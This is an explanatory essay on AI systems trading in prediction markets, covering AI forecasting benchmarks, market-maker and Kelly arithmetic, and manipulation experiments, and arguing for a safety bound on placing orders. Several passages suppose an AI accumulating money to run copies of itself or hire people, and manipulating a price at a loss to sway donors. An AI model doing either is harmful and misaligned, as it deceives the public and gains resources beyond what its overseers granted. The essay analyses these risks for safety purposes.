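# How trading in prediction markets could give an AI system influence, and the case for restricting it

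## What is a prediction market, and what would it mean for an AI to take part?

A prediction market is a market in contracts on future events. Each contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People will pay more for a contract if they think the event is more likely, so its price works as a public forecast. Suppose a company opens an account on such a market for an AI that forecasts elections well, puts money in and lets the AI trade. The AI might make more money, and its orders might shift a price that journalists quote as a candidate's chances. It would also hold contracts that gain value if one candidate wins. Whether any of this would give the AI enough influence to worry about, and whether designers should rule out such accounts, depends a good deal on how these markets work.

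The account itself is not hypothetical. For the benchmark *Prediction Arena* (2026), researchers gave several AI models real money to trade with on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Between 9 February and 9 March the models lost 22.6% on average on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. (A month is a short test, but it should discourage anyone from picturing a money machine.)

Economists have long had high hopes for these markets as forecasting tools. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites a comparison in which a small academic market on US presidential elections beat major opinion polls 451 times out of 591. Today's exchanges are far bigger. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) counts more than 3.1 million accounts that have traded on Polymarket since November 2022, in contracts with a face value of about $110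 billion. Most of this activity has little to do with foresight. Sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026). But the prices also reach people who never bet. In January 2026 Dow Jones announced that it would show Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. An article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats.

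### Contracts, prices and resolution

In a market on whether candidate A wins an election, a "yes" share pays $1 if A wins and a "no" share pays $1 if A does not, so one of each is always worth $1 together. If "yes" costs 70 cents, a buyer risks 70 cents to gain 30. Someone who thinks A has an 80% chance of winning expects the share to pay 80 cents on average, so they should buy it. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% should sell, or buy "no" at about 30 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance, which is why people read a price of 70 cents as a chance of roughly 70%.

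In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) showed when the price equals the average belief of the traders. In their simplest model, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is q buys w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. If wealth is unrelated to belief, supply equals demand when p is the mean belief. Otherwise, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. For example, if traders with $90,000 between them believe the probability is 50% and an AI with $10,000 believes it is 90%, the price is 54 cents. If the AI also has $90,000, the price is 70 cents, even though nobody has any new information.

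That model assumes a particular attitude to risk. The economist Charles Manski objected that under other assumptions, the price can be far from traders' average belief. If traders stake everything whenever the price differs from their belief, a price of $0.33 means only that a third of them think the event is more than 33% likely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as an extreme case. They find that price and average belief typically differ by no more than about a percentage point when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and their beliefs are moderately spread.

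Average belief can be wrong, and on elections it seems to err in a consistent direction. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that political prices are too close to 50 cents. Under a simple correction that Le offers as an illustration, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out. Le found that prices for sports and cryptocurrency contracts were much more accurate overall. So reading a price literally, as a probability, is least reliable in the markets where the election forecaster would trade. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a related bias in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts: cheap contracts win far less often than their buyers need to break even after fees.

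Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket set prices by dealing with one another through an order book, a list of the open offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). Polymarket's documentation gives the example of a best bid of $0.34 and a best ask of $0.40. The site then displays the midpoint, $0.37, but someone who wants to trade immediately must buy at $0.40 or sell at $0.34. If only 100 shares are on offer at $0.40 and the next seller wants $0.45, an order for 200 shares buys all 100 and raises the best ask. Liquidity is the amount that people can trade before the price moves appreciably, and it varies greatly between contracts. Polymarket sets no limit on the size of a trade.

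Someone must eventually rule on whether the event happened, using criteria that the exchange wrote in advance. This ruling is called the contract's resolution. On Kalshi, an Outcome Review Committee makes it, according to the survey of platforms in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). On Polymarket, a proposer reports the outcome to a system called UMA, anyone may dispute the report within two hours, and holders of UMA's digital token settle disputes by vote. The contract's wording, including its deadline, matters a great deal. Fan and colleagues report that one week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, the contract on a strike by 28 February traded at $0.20 and the one on a strike by 31 December at $0.75. Someone who saw only the cheaper contract could easily have concluded that traders thought a strike unlikely, when they mostly expected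 one later in the year.

### A market maker with a formula

An order book needs both buyers and sellers, and on obscure questions there may be nobody to trade with. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) points out that even interested traders have a reason not to post orders in an empty market, because doing so reveals what they know with little chance of any benefit. One solution is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by a fixed formula as people trade.

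The standard formula is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The big exchanges run on order books today, but the rule makes a useful test bench, because it lets anyone calculate exactly what a given trade costs and how far it moves the price. For a yes/no question, let y be the number of "yes" shares sold so far and n the number of "no" shares. Then

price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

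where b is a number that the operator picks when opening the market. To find the cost of a trade, take the quantity

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

before and after it. The trader pays the difference.

Let b be 10,000, and let the market on candidate A open with no shares sold, so that the price is $0.50. The AI buys 1,000 "yes" shares. Now y/b is 0.1, and the price is e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 1), or about $0.525. The shares cost 10,000 × ln((e^0.1 + 1) / 2), or $512.49 in total. That averages a little over 51 cents a share, more than the opening price, because each share costs slightly more than the one before. The AI collects $1,000 if A wins, for a profit of $487.51, and loses its $512.49 if A loses.

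The number b sets the liquidity. With b at 1,000 instead of 10,000, the same 1,000 shares would cost about $620 and raise the price from 50 cents to 73. Chen and Pennock define liquidity at a given moment as one divided by the slope of the price, which for this rule is b / (p(1 − p)). With b at 10,000, moving the price by one cent therefore takes about 400 shares at a price of 50 cents and about 1,100 at 90. Splitting a large order into small ones saves no money if no one else trades in between. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on pricing combined bets, notes that the total cost depends only on the starting and final share quantities.

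The operator pays for this readiness to trade. If traders push the price towards the truth, the operator loses money to them, and can regard the loss as a fee for their information. For a market that opens at 50 cents, its total loss to all traders, including the AI, cannot exceed b ln 2, or $6,931 when b is 10,000, however well they forecast.

### Forecasting without trading

The AI could also forecast without placing any order. It publishes a probability, say 70% for candidate A, and after the election someone grades it. The choice of grade takes some care. If the AI earned a point for landing on the right side of 50%, it would have no reason to state 70% rather than 99%. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The logarithmic rule is one of these.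 For a stated probability r,

score = ln(r) if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) if it does not.

Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 70% expects a score of −0.61 for stating 70%, −0.69 for stating 50%, and −0.76 for stating 90%.

Hanson built his market maker out of this rule. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and in return receives the score of the new report and pays the score of the old one. The scores are multiplied by b to convert them into dollars, so a trader who moves the price from p to r gains b ln(r/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it does not. In the market with b = 10,000, moving the price from 50 to 70 cents earns $3,365 if A wins and loses $5,108 if A loses. The cost formula gives the same result, since the trader buys 8,473 shares for $5,108 and makes a profit of $3,365 if each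 pays $1.

So an AI that trades against this market maker faces the same calculation as one that receives a logarithmic score, and each does best by revealing what it believes. This holds for one trade at a time, but a trader who plans to come back later might gain by misleading the others first. Scoring an AI's forecasts can therefore reward honesty without giving it a trading account. The score can stay in a spreadsheet, whereas a trade changes the public price and leaves the AI with a cash balance and a holding of contracts.

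AI safety researchers use the term oracle AI for a system whose only intended output is answers to questions. The election forecaster fits this definition as long as it only publishes probabilities, but not once it can place an order.

### Degrees of involvement and kinds of influence

An AI can be involved in a market to several degrees between having no involvement and running an account, and it helps to distinguish four of them.

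An AI that reads prices treats them as evidence, like polls. Nothing it does reaches the market.

When an AI publishes its probability for an event, people may act on it, including traders. An essayist in Asterisk who runs an AI forecasting company observes that chatbots already give implicit forecasts when people ask them questions such as whether new tariffs will survive in court.

An AI that advises a human trader recommends particular trades, but the trader decides whether to make them, places the orders and bears any losses. How much this limits the AI's role depends on the trader, because if they approve every recommendation without reading it, the AI is effectively trading.

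An AI that trades on its own account places the orders itself and can put its winnings into the next trade. It need not legally own the money, as long as it controls it. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a test that replays recorded Kalshi data, shows that an AI needs few tools to trade this way. Its agents can look up order books, cash and current holdings, and can place or cancel orders. Only placing and cancelling orders changes anything in the market. FutureSearch, the company mentioned in *Asterisk*, had AI forecasters trading in a play-money market as early as January 2024, and its founder reports that they outperformed most of the human traders.

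"Market participation" means placing orders, not reading prices or publishing a forecast. An AI that trades on its own account clearly participates, but it is less clear whether one that advises a human trader does.

Taking part could give an AI three kinds of influence, and buying 1,000 shares gives it a little of each. The first is money. If A's true chance is 70%, the AI's expected profit is about $188. The second is power over prices that others act on, since the purchase raises the market's displayed probability from 50% to 52.5%. The third is a stake in the outcome, because the AI will have $1,000 more if A wins than if A loses.

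A trader can make money, influence a price or have a stake in the outcome, and can do one of these without another. A trader can lose money on every order and still keep a price where it wants it for a while. An order too small to move any price still leaves its owner better off if the event goes one way. A trader who sells out before election day keeps the profit but no longer has a stake in the result. Showing that an AI could not get rich by trading therefore doesn't rule out its influencing prices or having a stake in the outcome.

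The proposed restriction would bar an AI system from placing orders in prediction markets, or tightly limit what it can stake there, but still let it read prices and publish forecasts. It would serve as a safety bound, which is a limit set in advance on what the system can do, meant to cap the harm even if its goals or judgement are bad.

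## How much money could an AI make by trading, and what would the money give it?

An AI makes money in a prediction market if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the prices are, by enough to cover the cost of trading. So its profit depends on its forecasting skill, how good the other traders are, and how much they are willing to bet. There is much better evidence on AIs' forecasting skill than on their trading profits.

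### How well AI systems forecast

Metaculus (2026), a platform that collects and scores forecasts, projected in February that AI systems could outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On Metaculus's own tests, AI systems have since come so close to the professionals that the difference is hard to measure.

In Metaculus's spring tournament, from January to April, 173 forecasting programs, or bots, answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions that counted, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus pooled the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared ones.

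On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is 100 ln(x/y), where x is the probability the bots gave to the outcome that occurred and y is the probability the professionals gave to it. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 50%. The bots score +18 if the event happens and −22 if it doesn't.

Over the 99 spring questions, the bot team averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer average of −0.26. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant, but Metaculus does not call the spring result a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish one. Individual professionals still did well. Nine of the ten outscored every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer.

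These figures describe the best bots, and most bots are much worse. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer entrants averaged −12.08 against the professionals. Off-the-shelf models with a simple prompt also lag behind. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one that Metaculus entered in its Spring 2026 Cup came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

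The Metaculus Cup is Metaculus's main contest for human forecasters, but bots may also enter. On 5 September 2026 a bot won it for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data. Earlier in the summer, forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

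One Cup is weak evidence, though. It has around fifty questions, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It also gives the most points to whoever stays close to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at all hours. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares these results to exhibition matches, and its author has been working with one of the competing AI companies. The essay also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

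AI systems seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the institute still rate them below top human forecasters on these questions. This weakness would probably reduce an AI's trading profits only slightly, because prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions.

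### What happened when they traded

A trader can make money by beating the market price, even if professional forecasters are more accurate. Beating the price might be easier than beating the forecasters, because Le and Bürgi and colleagues found biases in prices. But a trader pays costs that a forecaster does not, and the public tests of AI trading have gone badly. The models in *Prediction Arena* lost more than a fifth of their money on Kalshi in about a month.

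Arora and Malpani ran a smaller test on recorded data. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, $1,000 for each of four past Kalshi events and let it act every five minutes. It lost $110.62 in total, or 2.77%. A program that traded at random lost only 0.13%, mostly because it hardly traded. The best result, a gain of 1.67%, came from an old rule of thumb that buys when the price drops unusually far below its recent average and sells when the price rises unusually far above it. Nearly all of that gain came from one event, on the price of Bitcoin, where the language model also had its biggest loss.

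This result is a poor guide to what a good AI trader could do, because it covers only four events and GPT-4.1 nano is far weaker than current models. It does show how much a trader can lose by trading often. Under the fee schedule that Arora and Malpani used, Kalshi charges anyone who accepts an existing offer at price p a fee of 7% × p × (1 − p) per share, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. Anyone who posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it pays a quarter as much.

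The fee also limits arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices and requires no forecasting. Suppose only A or B can win an election, and "yes" costs 48 cents in the market on A and 49 cents in the market on B. Buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1 whoever wins. But the fees on the two shares come to 3.5 cents, so the trader would lose half a cent. Posting offers would cut the fees to less than a cent, but if someone accepted only one of the offers, the trader would be left with an ordinary bet.

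Some companies report profits from real trading. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch, the AI forecasting company, had made 6%, or $6,000, in the roughly three months since June on a Kalshi portfolio that began at $100,000.

*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports a far larger gain. It says Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, turned $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times puts the sum at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but gives no source. Astral Codex Ten reports $2 million, a figure its author heard from a founder and believes. The claim is unaudited, and the accounts differ on what the AI did. The founder "used AI tools" in one account, but his AI made the money in another, so the AI could have been anything from an adviser to a trader.

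People can also make a lot of money on these exchanges. KIOS's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026) profiles a 25-year-old in Atlanta who says he made $100,000 in one month, working about 100 hours a week. If the Preseen figure is right, it averages about $277,000 a month. That is less than three times as much, so the $35 is the strangest part of the claim.

### How fast a small stake could grow

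Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000. Whether that is believable depends on how quickly a trader with a given advantage can compound its gains.

Let p be the price of a "yes" share and q the true probability of the event, with q higher than p. The trader stakes a fraction f of their money on "yes". For each dollar they own, they end up with 1 − f + f/p dollars if the event happens and 1 − f dollars if it doesn't. Over a long series of bets these factors multiply, so the growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

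g = q ln(1 − f + f/p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

A small f wastes the advantage, and a large f risks heavy losses that later wins can't make up. The best choice is f = (q − p) / (1 − p), which people call the Kelly fraction, after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly. With that stake, the trader's money changes by a factor of q/p if they win and (1 − q) / (1 − p) if they lose, and the growth rate becomes

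g = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true probability and the price, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are.

If an event has a true probability of 60% and a contract on it costs 50 cents, the Kelly fraction, the share of its money the trader stakes, is 20%. Each bet therefore increases or reduces the trader's money by a fifth. The growth rate is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or 0.0201 per bet. At that rate, money doubles in about 34 bets and grows 57,000-fold in about 544. Making that many bets in seven months would take two or three a day, one after another.

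The arithmetic doesn't rule the claim out, but an advantage of ten percentage points on every bet is large. Halving the advantage makes growth about four times slower, so if the true probability were 55%, the growth rate would be 0.0050 and doubling would take 138 bets. Fees slow growth further by raising the price the trader pays. With a fee of 1.75 cents a share, doubling takes about 50 bets with the ten-point advantage and about 327 with the five-point one.

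The calculation also assumes that the trader knows the true probability. An AI has only its own estimate, and betting on an estimate that is too confident can be worse than not betting. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the truth is 60% and the AI believes 75%. It is right that the share is too cheap. But it stakes half its money, so each bet multiplies its wealth by 1.5 or by 0.5, and the average logarithm is −0.034. It would lose half its money about every 20 bets. (Careful traders stake well below the Kelly fraction for this reason.)

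If a trader always stakes the Kelly fraction implied by their own beliefs, their money grows at a rate equal to their average logarithmic score minus the price's, so we can convert Metaculus points into money. Beating the price by two points per yes/no question is the same advantage as knowing that a 50-cent share is worth 60 cents. The spring bot team averaged −2.51 points against the professionals on 63 yes/no questions. If the professionals' probabilities had been market prices, a bot team staking full Kelly fractions would have lost about four fifths of its money. The sample is small, and real prices don't come from ten professionals, but the result shows that an AI can be nearly as good as the best humans and still be unable to profit from betting against them.

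Luck also affects how much a trader makes. In the example with a ten-point advantage, the typical result after 544 bets is a 57,000-fold rise, but about one such trader in six would end up with less than a 550-fold rise. A trader with only a five-point advantage has a chance of roughly one in 5,000 of reaching 57,000-fold in the same number of bets. Big exchanges have a great many accounts, and nobody writes about the ones that lose their $35. So even if an audit confirmed the Preseen figure, it would be hard to tell how much of it came from skill.

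### Why accurate traders gain weight in the price

An AI that wins money in a market takes it from the other traders, so its influence on the next price grows relative to theirs.

A trader who stakes the Kelly fraction according to their own beliefs buys as many shares as a trader in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simplest model, so the price in a market of Kelly traders is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. In the earlier example, the AI has $10,000 and puts the probability at 90%, the other traders have $90,000 in total and put it at 50%, and the price is 54 cents. If the event happens, the AI's wealth is multiplied by 0.9/0.54, rising to $16,667, and the other traders' wealth falls to $83,333. If it doesn't happen, the AI's wealth falls to $2,174.

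These shifts follow the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each trader's share of the money corresponds to the probability that this trader has the right view, and each outcome changes that share as evidence would change the probability. Over many questions, money moves to whoever forecasts best, and the price moves toward that trader's forecasts.

Suppose the true probability is 60% on each of a long run of questions, and the AI forecasts exactly that while everyone else keeps believing 50%. If the AI starts with a tenth of the money, it typically has half after about 109 questions, and the price has risen from 51 cents to 55. Its growth rate is then a quarter of what it would be at 50 cents, because the price is already halfway to its forecast. The AI can never win more than the others have, so its wealth can rise at most tenfold, or by ln 10 =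 2.3 in logarithms. Since this growth equals the AI's lead over the price in logarithmic score, that lead, summed over every question the market will ever offer, can't exceed 2.3 either.

A real exchange isn't closed in this way, because new customers keep depositing money. Astral Codex Ten predicts that, if AI forecasters keep improving, bots will compete with one another for sports fans' money. Most people also don't stake anything close to Kelly fractions. Even so, an AI that wins and keeps its winnings in its account gains influence over prices simply by trading on its beliefs, even if it never tries to move a price.

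### What keeps the profits down

A trader who stakes 20% of their money on each bet puts down $7 when they have $35. When they have $2 million, they put down $400,000 and must find people willing to sell them 800,000 shares at 50 cents each. To keep compounding, the trader needs a market deep enough to take ever larger bets at the same price, and most markets aren't that deep.

Under Hanson's automated market maker, a trader who moves the price from 50 cents to r dollars gains b ln(r/0.5) if the event happens. When several people trade in turn, each starts at the price where the previous trader stopped, so their combined net gain is the same as if one trader had moved the price from 50 cents to the final price. The most they can gain between them is b ln 2, by moving the price all the way to $1. By symmetry, the limit is the same if the event doesn't happen. That is why the operator in the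 earlier example, with b at 10,000, could not lose more than $6,931.

An AI would need perfect foresight to collect that much. If the true probability is 60% and the AI moves the price from 50 to 60 cents, it wins $1,823 or loses $2,231, and its expected profit is $201. This is 0.0201, the same relative entropy as before, multiplied by the market's depth b instead of the trader's wealth. The AI needs $2,231 to make the whole trade, and having more money would not increase its profit. Once a trader has more money than it can use in its markets, its profits still add up across markets but no longer compound.

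To earn more, an AI must therefore trade in more markets, and there it has an obvious advantage over people. According to Astral Codex Ten, a skilled human may take hours to find a wrong price and work out what to bet, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can automate that work and bet on hundreds of markets a week. Suppose it finds 200 markets a week as deep as the one above, each priced ten points away from the true probability. In thirty weeks it would make about $1.2 million on average, which is roughly comparable to the Preseen claim. Even with perfect foresight in all 6,000 of those markets, it could make at most about $42 million.

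The founder seems to have run into such limits. Astral Codex Ten asked him whether he could multiply his money by a similar factor in the next seven months, which would have given him about $200 billion. He said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him for it. Even the $110 billion face value of the Polymarket contracts that Fan and colleagues counted would not have been enough to reach that total.

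Competition can quickly remove a profit. If rival bots have pushed a 50-cent price to 58 cents and the true probability is 60%, the remaining gain is two cents a share, and the fee takes 1.7 cents of that. A much better forecaster could still find mispriced contracts that rivals had missed, but it isn't clear how much better a forecaster can get. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in an Astral Codex Ten essay, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. If they are right, then as more good forecasters trade, prices in those markets will approach the best possible forecast and leave little profit. The essay's author generally disagrees with the pair but says he can't refute this prediction, and he expects the next year or two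 to settle it.

Some of these limits could loosen. Semafor's *A soccer team bet against itself* describes how the owners of a Spanish football club bet millions of dollars on Kalshi that the club would be relegated, to offset the revenue they would lose if it was. The trading firm Susquehanna took the other side and reportedly made more than $1 million when the club stayed up. Semafor reports that a lack of liquidity has held such deals back, and that firms like Susquehanna are starting to supply it. There will probably be more money to win, then, than the typical market offers today. But Susquehanna got the trade through a chain of intermediaries and could risk millions of dollars, and an AI with a small retail account could do neither, however good its forecast.

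On this evidence, a very good AI trader could plausibly make a few thousand to a few million dollars a year on today's prediction markets, though the upper end rests mostly on one unaudited claim. A runaway fortune looks implausible. However, FutureSearch told Astral Codex Ten's author that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market as a whole rises or falls. This too is a company's account of its own success, and the author grants that it could be luck. If it is even partly true, though, the same skill could earn far more in stocks, where there is much more money, and a ban that covered only prediction markets would not prevent that.

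### What the money could buy

Money is useful for almost any goal, which is why AI safety researchers worry about systems that can acquire it. An AI with money could rent computing power and run more copies of itself, or hire people to do what software can't, such as visiting a place or signing a document. It could also trade with larger stakes.

The sums above would buy a fair amount of this. Liang's winning bot cost a couple of thousand dollars in computing power and data, so FutureSearch's $6,000 profit would cover two or three such projects. Astral Codex Ten's author paid $8 for one FutureSearch forecast, and at that price $1.94 million would buy more than 240,000 of them. The full-time trader in Atlanta had earned $75,000 a year in his previous job as a financial risk analyst, and $1.94 million would pay about 25 people that salary for a year, which is enough to run a small organisation.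 However, Hindustan Times reports that four of the start-ups whose bots lost to Liang's had raised more than $15 million between them, so people who want to build AI systems can already get much more money from investors.

But an AI cannot normally spend the profit from its trades. The exchange's customer is a person or a company, and the balance in the account belongs to that customer, since an AI has no legal standing to own anything. For safety, control of the money matters more than ownership, and an AI can have some kinds of control without others. AI safety researchers call an action that a system can take an affordance. Placing an order, withdrawing money and paying a supplier are separate affordances. The agents in Arora and Malpani's benchmark could trade but had no tool for withdrawing money, so an AI in their position that won $1 million could spend it only on more contracts.

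There is little evidence so far of AI systems earning money and spending it on their own. The models in *Prediction Arena* perhaps came closest to earning it, since they traded with real money, but they lost money. In the profitable cases, people owned the accounts. FutureSearch owns the portfolio it uses to bet where its AI disagrees with the market, and the Preseen fortune, if it exists, belongs to a founder.

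An AI could still gain resources through its operator, even if it never received the money and didn't want anything. A company whose AI trades at a profit has a good reason to deposit more money, pay for more computing power and let the AI act with less supervision. It also has a reason to keep the system running if someone raises doubts about it. Barring the AI from withdrawing funds would not remove these incentives, because the company would still receive the profit.

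Barring an AI from placing orders would not entirely stop its forecasts from making money either, because companies also sell forecasts. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told The Straits Times that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, says some of its customers already use its AI when making trading decisions. Those customers place the orders and take the risk, and the AI's developer gets paid whether or not the trades succeed.

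## Could an AI change what people believe and decide by moving a price?

An AI with a trading account could manipulate a price, which means trading to move it away from the AI's own estimate in order to influence people who see it. The AI could do this even at a loss. Suppose it thinks candidate A has a 50% chance of winning an election but wants donors to give to A. It could buy "yes" shares until the market showed a 70% chance. It might want the donations because its operator does, or because they would help with some other task.

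The purchase can change donors' decisions only if it raises the price, the price stays up until donors or software acting for them check it, and the donors then give more than they otherwise would have. There is good evidence that trades can move prices for weeks, at least in small markets, but very little evidence on how much those price changes affect people's decisions.

### What it costs to move a price

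In the earlier market with b = 10,000, the move from 50 to 70 cents took 8,473 "yes" shares and $5,108. If A's true chance is 50%, those shares will pay about $4,236 on average, so the AI should expect to lose about $872. The same formula gives the cost of smaller and larger moves from 50 cents:

| New price | Shares bought | Amount paid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 2,007 | $1,054 | $50 |
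| 60 cents | 4,055 | $2,231 | $204 |
| 70 cents | 8,473 | $5,108 | $872 |
| 90 cents | 21,972 | $16,094 | $5,108 |

A trader who moves the price ten points loses, on average, less than a quarter as much as one who moves it twenty. The share counts and dollar amounts all grow in proportion to b, so in a market a hundred times as deep, a trader would spend about $511,000 to move the price from 50 to 70 cents and would lose about $87,000 on average.

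The AI would lose even less if nobody reacted. It could leave the price at 70 cents for a week, sell its shares back to the market maker and recover the full $5,108. (On a real exchange it would still lose the fees and the gap between the bid and the ask.)

Other traders can make manipulation much more expensive. If they still think A's chance is 50%, they will buy "no" shares until the price falls back, and the AI will have to spend another $5,108 to raise it again. If this happened every day for 30 days, the AI would spend about $153,000 and expect to lose about $26,000 to those traders.

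Forecasting skill reduces the cost of moving a price. Suppose the price is 50 cents and only the AI knows that A's true chance is 60%. If it buys until the price reaches 70 cents, its expected loss is only about $24, because its profit on the early shares nearly covers its loss on the later ones. Its expected profit would have been $201 if it had stopped at 60 cents, so exaggerating costs it about $225. But an AI that forecasts well could exaggerate like this in many markets, and its account would hardly shrink on average.

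### Whether the price stays moved

Economists have often assumed that a manipulated price will quickly return to where it was, because anyone who notices the error can profit by correcting it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded in a 2004 review that manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition.

This is hard to test against history because nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulator. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines alleged and actual attacks on US election markets, including the organised betting on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) analyses two years of individual transactions in the 2012 presidential market on the exchange Intrade, where a trader appeared to be attempting manipulation. A trader who is overconfident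 about a candidate can place the same orders as one who wants to inflate the candidate's odds, so even a complete record of trades may not show which of them was buying.

Experiments avoid the first problem, because the researchers decide when to trade. Rhode and Strumpf placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election, but an experiment with so few bets could easily miss a lasting effect. In the laboratory, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found in 2006 that small markets can resist manipulation. Deck, Lin and Porter presented contrary laboratory evidence in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011). The traders in such experiments are typically students betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, so neither result is strong evidence about election markets.

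The best evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, in which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) chose at random which prices to move. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded in a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. They bought "yes" in some markets until the price rose by five points, bought "no" in others until it fell by five points, and left the rest alone. They skipped any market where the bet would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, or about $2.

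The average gap between the raised and lowered markets was therefore ten points at first. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. So more than half the effect of a single cheap bet remained two months later, even though bots that look for wrong prices do much of the trading on Manifold.

Busier markets recovered faster. The average market had 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet. In markets with more traders than the median, prices went 33% of the way back within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Prices also went 47% of the way back on questions that Metaculus covered, compared with 23% on the rest, though chance could more easily explain this difference. Traders who can look up a second forecast have less need to treat the market price as evidence.

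Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets where people could cash out their winnings in dollars. This time they moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The effect shrank over the following days but was still there after six. At that cost, an AI could move a thousand such prices for less than $16,000, without the months of work a person would need.

In their model, prices don't fully return because traders who have limited money and dislike risk correct only part of an error. Some traders may also take the new price as evidence and come to believe it. In a simulated market of 11 traders with widely spread beliefs, the price went about 40% of the way back when traders formed their beliefs without looking at it. When they all adopted the price as their own belief, it didn't go back at all.

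It is unclear how far this applies to a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a market has more people to correct an error, which should help. But Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a move of a given size could last longer there, because undoing it would take a lot of money and because other traders may assume that anyone who spends so much knows something.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with one very rich bettor and 100 well-informed ones. The rich bettor always valued "yes" shares at 60 cents, ten cents more than their expected true value. That bettor needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

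The 40% figure depends on how extreme the rich bettor's valuation is. In the mathematical version of the model, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simplest model. Someone with 40% of the money whose valuation is ten cents too high therefore moves the price by four cents. The AI in the earlier example moved it by the same amount with 10% of the money and a belief of 90%. A determined manipulator could move the price with much less than 40% of the money, though 10% of a large election market is still a great deal of money.

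### When manipulation makes prices more accurate

Traders who push a manipulated price back expect to gain what the manipulator loses, so manipulation gives people a reason to study the market. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulation can therefore make prices more accurate on average. In their model, the manipulator cares about the price as well as profit, and the other traders are uncertain which price the manipulator wants. These traders allow for the direction in which they expect the manipulator to push, so a predictable push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading makes it more profitable to be well informed, so more traders pay to learn about the event.

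The simulations by Smart and colleagues partly support this. Well-informed bettors earned more when a rich, biased bettor was present, but the price still became less accurate as the rich bettor's share of the money grew.

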